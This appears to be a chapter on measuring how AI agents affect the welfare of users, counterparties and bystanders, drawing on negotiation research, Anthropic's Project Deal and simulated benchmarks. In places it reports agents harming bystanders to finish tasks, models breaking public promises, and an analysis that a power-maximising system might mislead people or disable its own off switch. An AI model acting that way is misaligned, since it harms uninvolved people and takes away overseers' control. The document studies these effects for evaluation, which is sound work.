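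To test it, Curhan and colleagues had 104 business students negotiate in pairs over the sale of recycling equipment. Each student was scored on the terms they agreed to. Students with higher scores tended to feel better about the outcome, but scores did not correlate significantly with how students felt about themselves, the process or the relationship.

The imperfect match isn't surprising. Outside a classroom, negotiators may know what a deal is worth to them, but they rarely know the best terms the other side would have accepted or what someone else would have got in their place. Higher ambitions can also improve the deal a person gets while making them less satisfied with it.

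These feelings contain information about later choices and performance that the scores do not. When the students later said whom they wanted as a teammate, in a choice that affected their grades, their feelings about the earlier negotiation predicted their answers and their scores did not. In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) studied two rounds of negotiation. Negotiators who felt better after the first round did better in the second, even after the researchers allowed for their first-round results.

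The questionnaire was designed for people who negotiate in person. A principal who sends an agent can judge the outcome, but may have no feelings about a process they didn't see. A counterparty may enjoy a friendly conversation with an agent that is overcharging them. Bystanders took no part, so most of the questions don't apply to them.

Life satisfaction questions ask how satisfied people are with their lives as a whole. Bystanders can answer them without knowing that an agent has affected them. But most effects of an agent are tiny compared with everything else in a person's life, so they are hard to detect. Suppose that vans lower residents' answers by 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and that answers typically vary by about 2 points either side of the average. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, evaluators would need about 25,000 people on streets with vans and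 as many on streets without. They would need far fewer people if they instead asked how often the vans woke them.

### Events

Evaluators can also count things that happen to people, such as an agent-controlled delivery robot injuring someone, a booking agent losing a reservation, or a letting agency's agent refusing to show somebody a flat. Injuries count as harm on almost any theory of welfare. Records of events can also reveal losses that people don't know about. For example, an applicant who hears nothing may assume that the flat has been let, when the agency's log shows that its agent rejected them.

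Evaluators who count refusals need a clear definition of a refusal, a total to divide by, and a baseline, such as how often human staff used to refuse people. Some refusals are justified, so evaluators also need to look at the reasons for at least a sample.

The available records often limit what evaluators can measure. Companies normally log their dealings with customers, so counterparties usually appear in the data, but companies have little reason to log what happens to people who aren't their customers. Rare events are also hard to measure. If evaluators watch 300 errands and see no injuries, they can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1 errand in 100 causes one. An agent that runs a million errands a year could still cause nearly 10,000 injuries.

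As the pilates class showed, counts also don't measure how much an event matters. Evaluators can record severity too, but they often have to ask the person how severe the event was.

### Options

Instead of asking what people got, evaluators can ask what they were still able to do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a way to calculate this. They intend it as a goal for AI systems, which would try to increase people's power to pursue whatever goals they may have, but evaluators could use the same formula as a measure. For person $h$, power is

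$$W_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(g)^{\zeta}$$

Here $W_h$ stands for power, not for welfare as in earlier formulas. The sum runs over all the goals $g$ that the person might have, and $V_h(g)$ is the chance that they would reach $g$ if they tried, given what they know, the mistakes they are likely to make and how others behave. An exponent $\zeta$ above 1 gives extra weight to goals that the person can reliably reach. Power is measured in bits. Someone who is sure to reach whichever of two goals they choose has 1 bit of power, and each doubling of the number of goals adds another bit.

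Suppose the removed gym member could certainly have gone for a run or visited a friend that evening, and had a 50 per cent chance of getting into the class. If $\zeta$ is 2, the sum is $1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25$ and her power is about 1.17 bits. Without the class it is 1 bit, so the agent reduced her power by about 0.17 bits. An evaluator can work this out without contacting her, which makes the measure attractive for assessing effects on bystanders.

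Heitzig and Potham also combine people's power in a way that protects those with few options. With their preferred setting, if everyone has at least 1 bit of power, giving one person more options, however many, can't make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options. The floors on individual losses discussed earlier have a similar purpose.

The measure doesn't require guessing what people want, but it also counts options they don't care about. The member loses 0.17 bits whether she loves pilates or was about to cancel. The result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides up the goals. An evaluator who counted each mat in the studio as a separate goal would make the class look more important.

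There is little evidence yet about how well this measure works. Heitzig and Potham tested it in a small grid world with one simulated human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. But their analysis of simple cases found that a system that maximises this quantity might mislead people about each other's behaviour, or disable its own off switch, if that increased people's power overall. They call for tests with real people. Until then, the measure seems best suited to simulations in which the evaluator already knows every option.

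### A standard list of indicators

Organisations that don't want to choose measures from scratch can start with IEEE 7010, a recommended practice from a professional body for engineers. It is for assessing how AI affects human well-being, the standard's word for welfare. In its summary of the standard's scope, IEEE (2020) mentions both intended and unintended users and effects.

Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who belonged to the group that wrote the method, describe it in *IEEE 7010*. An organisation first works out whom its system affects or might affect, including bystanders, and interviews some of these stakeholders. It then picks indicators from twelve areas of life, such as health, work, community and the environment, and records where each indicator came from and why it was chosen. Finally, it collects baseline data and repeats the measurements over time.

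The list doesn't depend on a single theory of welfare. It covers people's feelings, economic circumstances and health, and it draws on indicators that researchers have already tested. But Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that some of these indicators were designed for whole countries, while an AI system may affect only a few people. The standard lets organisations adapt them. An organisation that rewrites a national question about noise to ask about vans on one street gets a more relevant answer, but can no longer compare it with the national figures.

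The standard also assesses one organisation's product or service at a time, so, like an Article 27 assessment, it can miss effects that arise only when several systems interact.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (published 24 April 2026) allows a comparison between money and self-report for the same people. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a week-long market for second-hand goods among 69 employees in San Francisco.

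Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for a personal agent. Each participant had a budget of \$100, which they later received as a gift card, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the messaging platform Slack without consulting anyone.

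Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50 per cent chance of getting the smaller and weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The same person, with the same belongings and instructions, could therefore have a strong agent in one market and a weak one in another.

Participants then saw their results from all four markets and answered a survey, without knowing which market was real. Afterwards, Anthropic revealed that the real market was one of the two where everyone had Opus. The agents in that market had made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000 in total, and the participants met to exchange the goods their agents had traded, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

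The table shows the main differences between having Opus and having Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Measure | Result with Opus, compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | \$2.68 higher | 0.030 |
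| Price paid as buyer | \$2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |
| Fairness of deals (1 to 7) | 4.05, compared with 4.06 | not stated |
| Preferred set of deals | 17 people chose Opus, 11 chose Haiku | 0.345 |

The mean price across all four markets was \$20.05, so the price effects are about 13 per cent for sellers and 12 per cent for buyers. Some individual gaps were much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for \$65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for \$38.

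These estimates compare prices for the same item, but which deals went through was not random. Anthropic notes that the estimates may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding promising buyers and sellers. It also reports that Opus sellers got an average of \$24.18 from Haiku buyers and \$18.63 from Opus buyers. Those averages cover different sets of items, which may explain some of the \$5.55 gap.

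The Opus agents' price advantage only moved money between participants, so it shows who gained but not whether total welfare rose. Their extra deals could have raised the total, since people trade things that the buyer values more than the seller does. But Haiku agents might otherwise have made some of those deals.

Prices also leave out some of what participants cared about. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Even at an excellent price, the purchase could have been useless to him. Another agent offered a free day with its principal's dog, and a colleague's agent accepted. That day may have been worth more than most of the purchases on any of the three theories of welfare. A participant called Mark asked his agent not to haggle because he wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice. If his agent sold something for \$3 less as a result, he may still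 have got what he wanted.

Anthropic also asked participants whether they would pay for a service like this, and 46 per cent said yes. This suggests many of them benefited from it, but the answers don't include an amount, so they can't be used to calculate anyone's surplus.

### Whether people noticed

The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that participants with weaker agents "had no idea they were losing out". Anthropic calls the inequality imperceptible to participants, but adds that the experiment wasn't designed to look into this closely. If the claim is true, evaluators can't rely on satisfaction surveys to find people whose agents serve them badly.

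No participant lost money by having a weaker agent, because everyone had Opus in the market whose deals were carried out. The people who supposedly failed to notice their losses were judging deals that never took place. Any of the four markets might have been the real one, so they had some reason to take the survey seriously, but a hypothetical overpayment of a few dollars may not have bothered them much. The price differences also added up to only about \$15 per person, since the average participant made between five and six deals in each market.

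In one respect, differences were easier to notice in the survey than they would be in real life, because participants could compare the same belongings across four markets. A customer whose agent sells a bike for \$38 never sees the market in which it sold for \$65.

The best evidence comes from the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results. Anthropic used a two-sided sign test, which calculates how often a split at least this uneven would occur if each person were equally likely to prefer either:

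$$p = 2\sum_{k=17}^{28} \binom{28}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{28} \approx 0.345$$

If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time, so the survey doesn't show that people preferred the stronger model's deals. It doesn't show that they were indifferent either, because it was too small to detect a moderate preference reliably. For the p-value to fall below 0.05, at least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus's deals. If the true share were 61 per cent, as in this sample, a survey of 28 would reach that threshold only about one time in six. Even if the true share were 70 per cent, it would fall short almost half the time. Anthropic would have needed about 170 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 61 per cent preference.

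The satisfaction ratings are similarly inconclusive. Participants rated Opus deals 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the p-value implies a margin of error of about half a point. The true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.7 points.

The average fairness ratings, 4.05 and 4.06, are almost identical, but an average near 4 doesn't show that the deals seemed fair. The scale ran from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other, with 4 in the middle, so two deals rated 1 and 7 have the same average as two deals rated 4. If participants sometimes lost as buyers and sometimes as sellers, their ratings could cancel out. The average distance from 4 would be a better measure of how unfair the deals seemed. It still wouldn't measure welfare directly because, as Curhan and colleagues point out, people can be pleased with a deal that they admit is unfairly good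 for them.

The 11 people who preferred their Haiku results hadn't necessarily overlooked a bad price. They ranked whole sets of purchases and sales, and someone might sensibly prefer the set that included a bike they wanted, even at a worse price. A survey would have to ask people about the price to find out whether they notice a bad one.

Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and ranked the four markets, and 52 finished it. The eight who never started could have changed the result, but only in an extreme case. If all eight had used both models and preferred Opus, the split would have been 25 to 11 and the p-value about 0.03. If all eight had preferred Haiku, the split would have been 17 to 19. Attrition is a bigger worry for any questions after the ranking, because a quarter of the participants didn't finish, and those who were bored or annoyed with their deals may have been more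 likely to stop.

The participants were also volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents. This doesn't bias the comparison between the two models, because participants were randomly assigned to a model regardless of how keen they were on AI, but their answers may still not be typical of other people's. Employees trading with colleagues may hesitate to call a deal unfair. They may also be unusually pleased by an agent that haggles in the style of a down-on-his-luck cowboy, which one of them had requested. Of the results, the 46 per cent who would pay for the service is probably the least representative of the general public.

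On this evidence, stronger agents probably get better prices, and any effect on satisfaction was too small for this survey to detect. Project Deal doesn't establish that people don't notice the difference, though this is plausible, particularly when they see only one outcome.

### Choosing at least two measures

For each person, evaluators should use at least one measure that doesn't depend on the person knowing what happened, and at least one based on what the person tells them. Prices, records of events and lists of remaining options can show a loss that the person is unaware of. But only the person can say, for example, that they already own a snowboard or that they would rather be thought generous than get another \$3.

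For the gym case, the measures might be these:

| Party | Measure that doesn't depend on their knowing | Measure they supply |
|---|---|---|
| The man who used the agent | Whether he got into a class he would otherwise have missed | Whether he accepts how the agent got him the place |
| The gym | Staff time spent correcting bookings | How much the manager minds the breach of the booking rules |
| The removed member | Whether she missed a class she would otherwise have attended | How much the class mattered to her that week |

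The two measures should also come from different sources. If an agent writes the record of a sale and its principal reads only that record before rating the sale, an error in the record will distort both measures.

When the measures disagree, averaging them would hide the most useful information. Someone who got a bad price but rated the deal highly could be unaware that the price was bad, or could know and not mind. To find out which, evaluators in a market like Project Deal could ask participants to rate their deals, show them what a stronger agent got for the same items, and ask again. If the ratings drop, they were probably high partly because participants didn't know a better deal was possible, though some of the drop may come from irritation at the news.

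Bystanders often can't give a useful answer until somebody tells them what happened. The removed member may have thought the class was full. Before explaining what the agent did, an evaluator could ask her how much she had wanted to go, so that any anger at the agent doesn't affect her answer.

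## Measuring effects on bystanders in simulations

An evaluator would have to find the removed gym member and ask her what she lost. In a simulation, the evaluator can write a bystander into the environment, decide in advance what is good or bad for her, and calculate her loss after every run. The evaluator can also replay the same week without one of the agents' actions, which is impossible at a real gym.

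### How to add a bystander

Suppose an accountancy firm, a design studio and a violin teacher rent rooms in the same small building. The firm and the studio each have an agent that can change the building's settings, and the teacher has none. She gives four lessons after 5 p.m. on Tuesdays. The firm tells its agent to cut \$15 a week from the firm's heating costs, and the agent earns one point if it succeeds.

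The designer begins by giving the teacher a payoff but no moves. Her payoff is \$40 for each lesson that takes place, and a lesson takes place if the pupil is well, the heating is on and the front door is open. She can't turn the heating back on, complain or bargain with the agents, so her own choices can't change her payoff. Many real bystanders are in a similar position because they don't know that an agent is involved.

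The evaluator has to keep the bystander's payoff out of the agents' rewards to see how they treat people nobody has told them to protect. But the firm's agent needs some way to find out about her lessons, such as a shared calendar. Otherwise, even a very careful agent could cancel them by accident.

The environment then records the teacher's payoff before and after each action. This payoff should be $W(s)$, the amount she would earn that week if the building stayed in state $s$. Her earnings so far would miss delayed losses. If an agent changes the heating timer on Monday, for example, she loses nothing until Tuesday. An action that changes the state from $s$ to $s'$ changes her payoff by $W(s') - W(s)$.

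Suppose that a pupil falls ill on Monday, which lowers $W$ from \$160 to \$120. The firm's agent then sets the whole building's heating to go off at 5 p.m., and $W$ drops to zero. In this run the record is easy to read, but several agents may act between two readings in a busier one. To find out what a particular action $a$ cost her, the evaluator copies the final state $s_T$, reverses only the change that $a$ made, and recalculates her payoff:

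$$L(a) = W(s_T^{-a}) - W(s_T)$$

Here $s_T^{-a}$ is the final state with that one change reversed. Reversing the timer change brings back three lessons, so the agent's action cost the teacher \$120. The fourth pupil is still ill, so the evaluator doesn't attribute that \$40 loss to the agent.

The last step is to make sure that the agent could have avoided the harm. In this building, it could have turned down the radiators on the firm's own floor and saved the same \$15.

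| What the firm's agent does | Firm saves | Agent's return | Teacher loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns off the building's heating at 5 p.m. | \$15 | 1 | \$120 |
| Turns down the firm's own radiators | \$15 | 1 | \$0 |
| Nothing | \$0 | 0 | \$0 |

A simulated task can test whether an agent avoids harming bystanders if the obvious solution harms someone and a more careful one doesn't. Designers should try both solutions before they test any agent. If the careful one doesn't work, the agent has to choose between completing its task and protecting the bystander, which may also be worth studying but is a different test.

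Researchers can also build a second version in which the teacher's room has its own boiler, so the firm's task is the same but the timer change is harmless. If an agent chooses the timer equally often in both versions, the lessons probably had no influence on its choice. If it chooses the timer less often in the first version, it seems to have taken the lessons into account.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) uses this construction in FavorBench, a set of programming tasks in which one agent can do another a favour by changing a shared file. On trap tasks, 43.7 per cent of completed favours caused attributable harm to an absent team.

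### When two actions cause the same loss

Removing the two delivery companies one at a time missed most of the harm to the households, and undoing actions one at a time can miss a harm completely. Suppose the studio's agent also sets the front door to lock at 5 p.m. If the evaluator reverses only the timer change, the pupils can't get in, and if the evaluator reverses only the lock, the building is cold. Neither reversal brings back a lesson, so $L(a)$ is zero for both actions, although together they cost the teacher \$120.

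Reversing one agent's action at a time can also overcount the loss. Suppose the lessons can go ahead with either the central heating or a portable heater, and one agent turns off the central heating while the other takes away the portable heater. Reversing either action restores all three lessons, so each agent appears to have caused a loss of \$120, and the two losses add up to twice what the teacher lost.

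To catch both errors, evaluators can reverse the actions one at a time and then all together. If the separate losses don't add up to the joint loss, the actions interacted, and the joint loss is what the teacher actually lost. If evaluators also need to divide the loss between the agents, they can use the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average amount each agent's action adds to the loss across every possible order of the actions. In both examples, this is \$60 per agent.

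Agents also respond to one another, which makes these effects harder to measure. The studio's agent may have locked the door early only because it noticed that the building was cold. Reversing the timer change in the final state leaves the door locked, so the calculation misses this consequence. The evaluator could instead go back to Monday, block the timer change and run the rest of the week again. That would include the studio's response, but language models often act differently when they repeat a task, so a single rerun might differ for reasons unrelated to the heating, and the evaluator would need many reruns with the timer change and many without it. Reversing one change in the final state takes less computation and gives an exact result, but it measures only the effect of that change with everything else held fixed.

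### Harm per action and harm per task

After many such tests, an evaluator needs two rates to compare models. Suppose models A and B each attempt 100 trap tasks. Each model changes a shared setting and completes the task in some cases, and does nothing in the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which it acts | 60 | 20 |
| Tasks on which it harms the bystander | 24 | 10 |
| Harm per action | 40% | 50% |
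| Harm per task | 24% | 10% |
| Tasks completed without harm | 36 | 10 |

Model B causes more harm per action than model A but less harm per task, because it acts on fewer tasks. Harm per task is the share of tasks on which a model acts multiplied by its harm per action, which is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ for A and $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$ for B.

The teacher would prefer to share a building with B, since she cares about how many lessons she loses, not how many changes the agent made. A developer who wants to know how carefully each model chooses its actions should look at harm per action. The developer can also use that rate to estimate how much harm B might cause if it became more active. If an update led B to act on 60 tasks and half of its actions still caused harm, it would harm the teacher on 30 tasks, more than A does.

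If an evaluator published only harm per task, a model that never did anything would get a perfect score. With only harm per action, a model could look better by making many trivial, harmless changes. Neither rate includes the benefits, so the table also needs the last row, which shows that A completes 36 tasks harmlessly and B only 10.

Harm per action is also the less certain of the two measures here, because B acted only 20 times. If these were real results, chance could easily explain the difference between 40 and 50 per cent, but it would rarely produce one as large as that between 24 and 10 harmful tasks in 100. The models may also have acted on different tasks. If B acted only on the hardest ones, its higher rate might not mean it was less careful, so the evaluator should compare them on the tasks where both acted.

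Neither rate measures the size of each loss, but the simulation already calculates it, so evaluators can also report the average loss per action and per task.

### Customers in a simulated market

Few of the best-known measures of welfare in simulations work like this. The measure of customer welfare in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close to capturing people's interests. In the paper's simulated market, each customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with their agents and pays for an order. The customers want a meal from a Mexican restaurant or work from a contractor, with requirements such as live music or parking. The market comes in two sizes, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and the other with 100 customers and 300 businesses.

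Customer $i$ gets this utility from transaction $j$:

$$U_{ij} = V_i F_{ij} - P_j$$

$V_i$ is the value to the customer of having the whole request met, $P_j$ is the price, and $F_{ij}$ is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed transactions. The designers set $V_i$ at twice the average price of the items the customer wants. If those items cost \$11 on average, the customer gains \$12 from a suitable restaurant that charges \$10. If the customer asked for live music and the restaurant has none, they lose \$10, because the meal then counts as worth nothing.

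Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with simple ways of choosing, such as picking at random among restaurants that serve the right dishes, and with the best possible total. When the search tool gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best total. With ordinary keyword search, the stronger models still did better than random choice and than choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without checking the other requirements.

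In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced consumer welfare by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because agents tend to accept the first offer. In a separate test, agents chose the first offer between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market. An evaluator who counted only completed orders could have missed the loss in welfare, since an agent that accepts a poor first offer still completes an order.

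The measure counts only customers, and every customer has an agent. Businesses take part in the market, but their revenue isn't counted, so a price rise of \$1 lowers welfare by \$1 even though a restaurant receives the money. The measure also omits harm to a restaurant's competitors. In another experiment, some restaurants' descriptions falsely warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. If such a warning sends a customer to an equally good restaurant at the same price, consumer welfare stays the same, but the falsely accused restaurant loses a sale. People outside the market, such as those who live above a restaurant with live music, have no payoff. Researchers could add one, because the environment lets them change how they calculate utility.

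### Players and residents

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "collective welfare" to mean something other than the total of individual payoffs. They tested whether nine language models keep public promises in six games. In each test, they assigned the model an announcement, such as how many fish it would catch, and told it what the other players had announced. The model then chose its action privately. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of cases.

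Shi and colleagues gave each game its own collective measure to judge whether a broken promise harmed the group. In four of the six games, two outcomes can have the same score even though the players' total payoffs differ greatly. The table gives examples with four players.

| Game | Collective measure | Two outcomes with the same score | Total payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 1 if anyone volunteers, otherwise 0 | One volunteers; all four do | 3; 0 |
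| El Farol Bar | 1 if no more than half go to the bar, otherwise 0 | One goes; two go | 10; −10 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 1 if the catch is no more than three fish per player, otherwise 0 | They catch 12 fish; they catch none | 12; 0 |
| Weakest Link | The lowest effort anyone makes | All make no effort; one makes none and three make an effort of 5 | 0; −30 |
| Diner's Dilemma | The total bill, where lower is better | None | – |
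| Public Goods | Total contributions | None | – |

The oddest case is the bar, where the collective measure rates a half-full bar as a good outcome even though, under the published rules, the bar is then overcrowded and each player who went gets −5. This doesn't change how the study classifies any broken promise, because the player's own payoff determines the classification in the affected cases. But it would mislead anyone who read the measure as the group's welfare.

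In the Weakest Link game, the choice of welfare measure can change how a broken promise is classified. Each player's payoff is three times the lowest effort minus twice their own. Suppose that three players announce efforts of 5, 5 and 1, and that the first then makes no effort. That player's payoff rises from −7 to 0, and the other two lose 3 each. The lowest effort falls from 1 to 0, so the change would count as selfish under the study's measure. But the players' total payoff rises by 1, so the change would count as "win-win" if the total were used instead. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions of welfare could move broken promises from one category to another.

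Shi and colleagues are careful to calculate each rate only over situations in which that kind of broken promise was possible. In the Public Goods game, for example, a player can gain from breaking a promise only at the group's expense, so the game does not count towards the rate for promises broken for gain without harming the group. Models broke promises in 72.9 per cent of the situations where they could benefit without lowering the collective measure, and in 38.4 per cent of those where they could benefit by lowering it. A test with bystanders could likewise leave out tasks on which no available action could harm anyone.

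None of the six measures includes anyone who isn't playing, such as the restaurant in the Diner's Dilemma. In that game, the diners split the bill equally, and an expensive dish costs \$8 instead of \$2. The collective measure improves when they order cheap dishes, but the restaurant takes in \$6 less for each one.

A study of how language models choose where to live does add up individual payoffs, and then compares the total with the best one possible. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, placed 225 agents in nine blocks with room for 50 residents each. A resident's utility depends only on how full the block is. If $\rho$ is the share of places taken, the utility is

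$$f(\rho) = \begin{cases} 2\rho & \text{if } \rho \le 0.5 \\ 1.5 - \rho & \text{if } \rho > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Everyone gets the maximum of 1 if each block holds 25 people. But a slightly crowded block is better than a slightly empty one, so residents of emptier blocks have a reason to move to fuller ones, which can leave the group worse off. The prompts asked agents to consider both their own utility and the total. Li and colleagues divided the final arrangement's total utility by the best possible total and called this ratio the Price of Anarchy. When agents had no message board for discussing what to do, the ratio was about 0.856 for two OpenAI models, o1-mini and o3-mini, and 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models.

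Li and colleagues warn that the ratio can be high even when some blocks are nearly empty, and they also report a Gini coefficient for the number of people in each block. For o3-mini, the ratio is 0.8558 and the Gini coefficient is 0.2173. Both figures would fit, for example, 32 people in each of six blocks, 31 in a seventh, 2 in an eighth and nobody in the ninth. The two people in the eighth block would have a utility of 0.08 each, while everyone else would have at least 0.86.

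Only the 225 residents count towards the ratio. A shopkeeper in the empty block or a family hoping to move into the area would not affect it. The best possible total also includes only the residents, so a ratio of 1 means that the agents found the best arrangement for them, which may not be the best one for everybody.

### Counting tasks

In the studies above, the people who count are all represented by agents that make choices. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, instead tested how one language model treats 12 recipients who depend on its decisions. The model hands out tasks one at a time, and the benchmark treats each task as a work opportunity. A recipient's welfare is the number of tasks it has received. The score is

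$$\text{Score} = (1 - \text{Gini}) \times \text{ROI}$$

The Gini coefficient here measures how unequally tasks are divided among the recipients. Return on investment (ROI) is the number of successful answers divided by the cost of producing them, which depends on their length. Some recipients are much better at the tasks than others, so the model can raise ROI by giving the better ones most of the work, or share the work more equally and accept a lower ROI.

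A version of DeepSeek-V3 scored highest among 20 language models, at 30.13. A simple rule that always gives the next task to whoever has had the fewest, and breaks ties in favour of the recipient with the best return, scored 36.46. Another rule, which favours the most efficient recipients, scored 31.24 with a very unequal distribution, so the combined score can be high for different reasons.

Like the violin teacher, the recipients can't refuse a task or ask for more. But they are small language models, and nobody checked whether receiving tasks is good for them. For people, it depends on the work. A freelancer with no income might be glad of ten jobs, while an employee on a fixed salary might prefer two. The benchmark also doesn't measure effects on people who would rely on the answers, although wrong answers do lower the return.

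### When the evaluator doesn't know what the bystander wants

The violin teacher's designer knew exactly what she wanted. An earlier approach doesn't require this. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed that an agent should consider a range of things that other people might value. They represented each possibility by a value function $V$, which gives the total future reward that somebody can expect from a given state of the world, and assigned it a probability $P(V)$. When the agent finishes its task and leaves the world in state $s'$, it receives this extra reward:

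$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

The "caring coefficient" $\alpha_2$ sets how much weight the agent gives to others, and $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. Different value functions can represent different people, or different guesses about the same person.

Evaluators can use the same idea to estimate harm without adding it to any agent's reward. Suppose they think there is a 70 per cent chance that the teacher will lose \$120 if the heating goes off early, and a 30 per cent chance that she doesn't teach on Tuesdays and would gain \$20 because she finds the room too warm. Her expected loss is $0.7 \times 120 - 0.3 \times 20 = \$78$. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that considers only the worst case, which here is a loss of \$120, and a version that gives no credit for improvements, which here gives an expected loss of \$84. An evaluator who wants to protect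 bystanders from rare disasters might prefer the worst case, although it lets one very unlikely possibility decide the result.

In one of their experiments, two agents each have to make a box, and both need the only key to the factory. One of them learns how to act, while the other follows fixed rules. The weight that the first agent gives to the second determines what it does with the key:

| Weight on the other agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
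|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| More than 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent gives the second almost no weight, it leaves with the key, and the second can't finish its box. Returning the key would raise the second agent's reward by 90 points and lower the first's by only 1, so a weight just above 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it. You could barely tell from the first agent's own reward whether it had done so, since that changes only from −24 to −25. If the weight is more than 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which moves 8 points from the first agent to the second and leaves the total unchanged.

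Too much concern for one party can harm others. In one example, an agent can walk through someone's garden, and the owner loses 20 points each time anyone does. When the agent gives the owner ten times as much weight as itself, it loses 50 points by building a fence, and a third agent then has to take a longer route.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't give a method for finding a realistic set of value functions or their probabilities, but they suggest observation, simulation or asking many people. They warn that an agent with the wrong information may harm people while appearing to help them. They add that the weights may be hard to choose because different agents' rewards can be on very different scales.

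MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark based on text adventure games, labels events in the games, including harm to other characters, so that evaluators can compare an agent's points with the harm it did to get them. Labels can cover many kinds of harm without a formula for each character's payoff, but someone still has to decide what counts as harm. Labels also don't establish what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, so a bystander's payoff is more useful for measuring how much an agent's action harmed them.

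### What the designer assumes

Whichever method evaluators use, a simulated payoff is the designer's assumption about what the affected party values, and changing that assumption can change which agent scores best. Suppose that the average price of a meal in Magentic Marketplace is \$11. One agent always meets its customer's requirements and pays \$12, while another pays \$8 but misses a requirement one time in five. If the designers value a suitable meal at twice the average price, or \$22, the first agent produces an average utility of \$10 and the second \$9.60. If they value it at one and a half times the average price, or \$16.50, the second agent does better, with an average utility of \$5.20 compared with \$4.50 for the first.

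Bansal and colleagues chose twice the price so that a customer who pays the average price gains as much as the restaurant receives. That makes the numbers easy to work with, but it isn't evidence of how much people enjoy their meals. Evaluators can partly address this by calculating the value at which their conclusion would change. Here that value is \$20 a meal, close enough to \$22 that they shouldn't put much trust in the ranking.

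The conclusion about the heating depends much less on the payoff. The timer change saves the firm \$15 and cancels three lessons, so it causes a net loss if each lesson is worth more than \$5 to the teacher. The designer assumed \$40, but \$20 or \$60 would lead to the same conclusion.

Changing the price of a lesson doesn't test the assumption that the teacher can't respond. A real teacher might bring a heater or move the lessons to Wednesday, and her loss could then be much smaller than \$120. She might also lose a pupil for good, which would cost her more. Evaluators can build versions of the simulation with these responses and measure how much the loss changes, but only for responses they have thought of.

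Trying different payoff amounts also wouldn't reveal that the designer had misunderstood what the violin teacher wants. If she had been hoping for an evening off, her payoff would have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. Evaluators would have to ask a real violin teacher to find that out.

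## Measuring effects on people in real deployments

In a simulation, an evaluator can rerun a day when agents turned off a building's heating, this time leaving it on, and compare whether lessons take place. In a real building, researchers see only one of these outcomes, so they have to estimate the other by looking at people or places that the agents didn't affect. Such people can be hard to find when many agents are at work.

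### Users, non-users and everyone

The usual way to test a medicine is to give it to a random half of the participants and compare them with the other half. This also works for an agent that affects only its own user, such as one that sorts holiday photos. It fails if agents change what happens to people who don't have one, which statisticians call interference, because those people no longer show what life would be like without agents.

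Suppose an agent orders taxis by tracking where drivers are and booking a nearby car before its user is ready to leave. Researchers give the agent to a random half of a town's taxi passengers. Users then wait 10.0 minutes on average and non-users wait 13.5, so the agent seems to shorten waits by 3.5 minutes.

In similar towns where nobody has an agent, however, the average wait is 12.0 minutes. Compared with those towns, users waited only 2.0 minutes less, and non-users waited 1.5 minutes more because the agents had already taken the nearest taxis. The average gain over everyone is $0.5 \times 2.0 - 0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.25$ minutes, or 15 seconds. A larger trial in the same town would estimate the 3.5-minute difference between users and non-users more precisely, but it still wouldn't measure the average gain.

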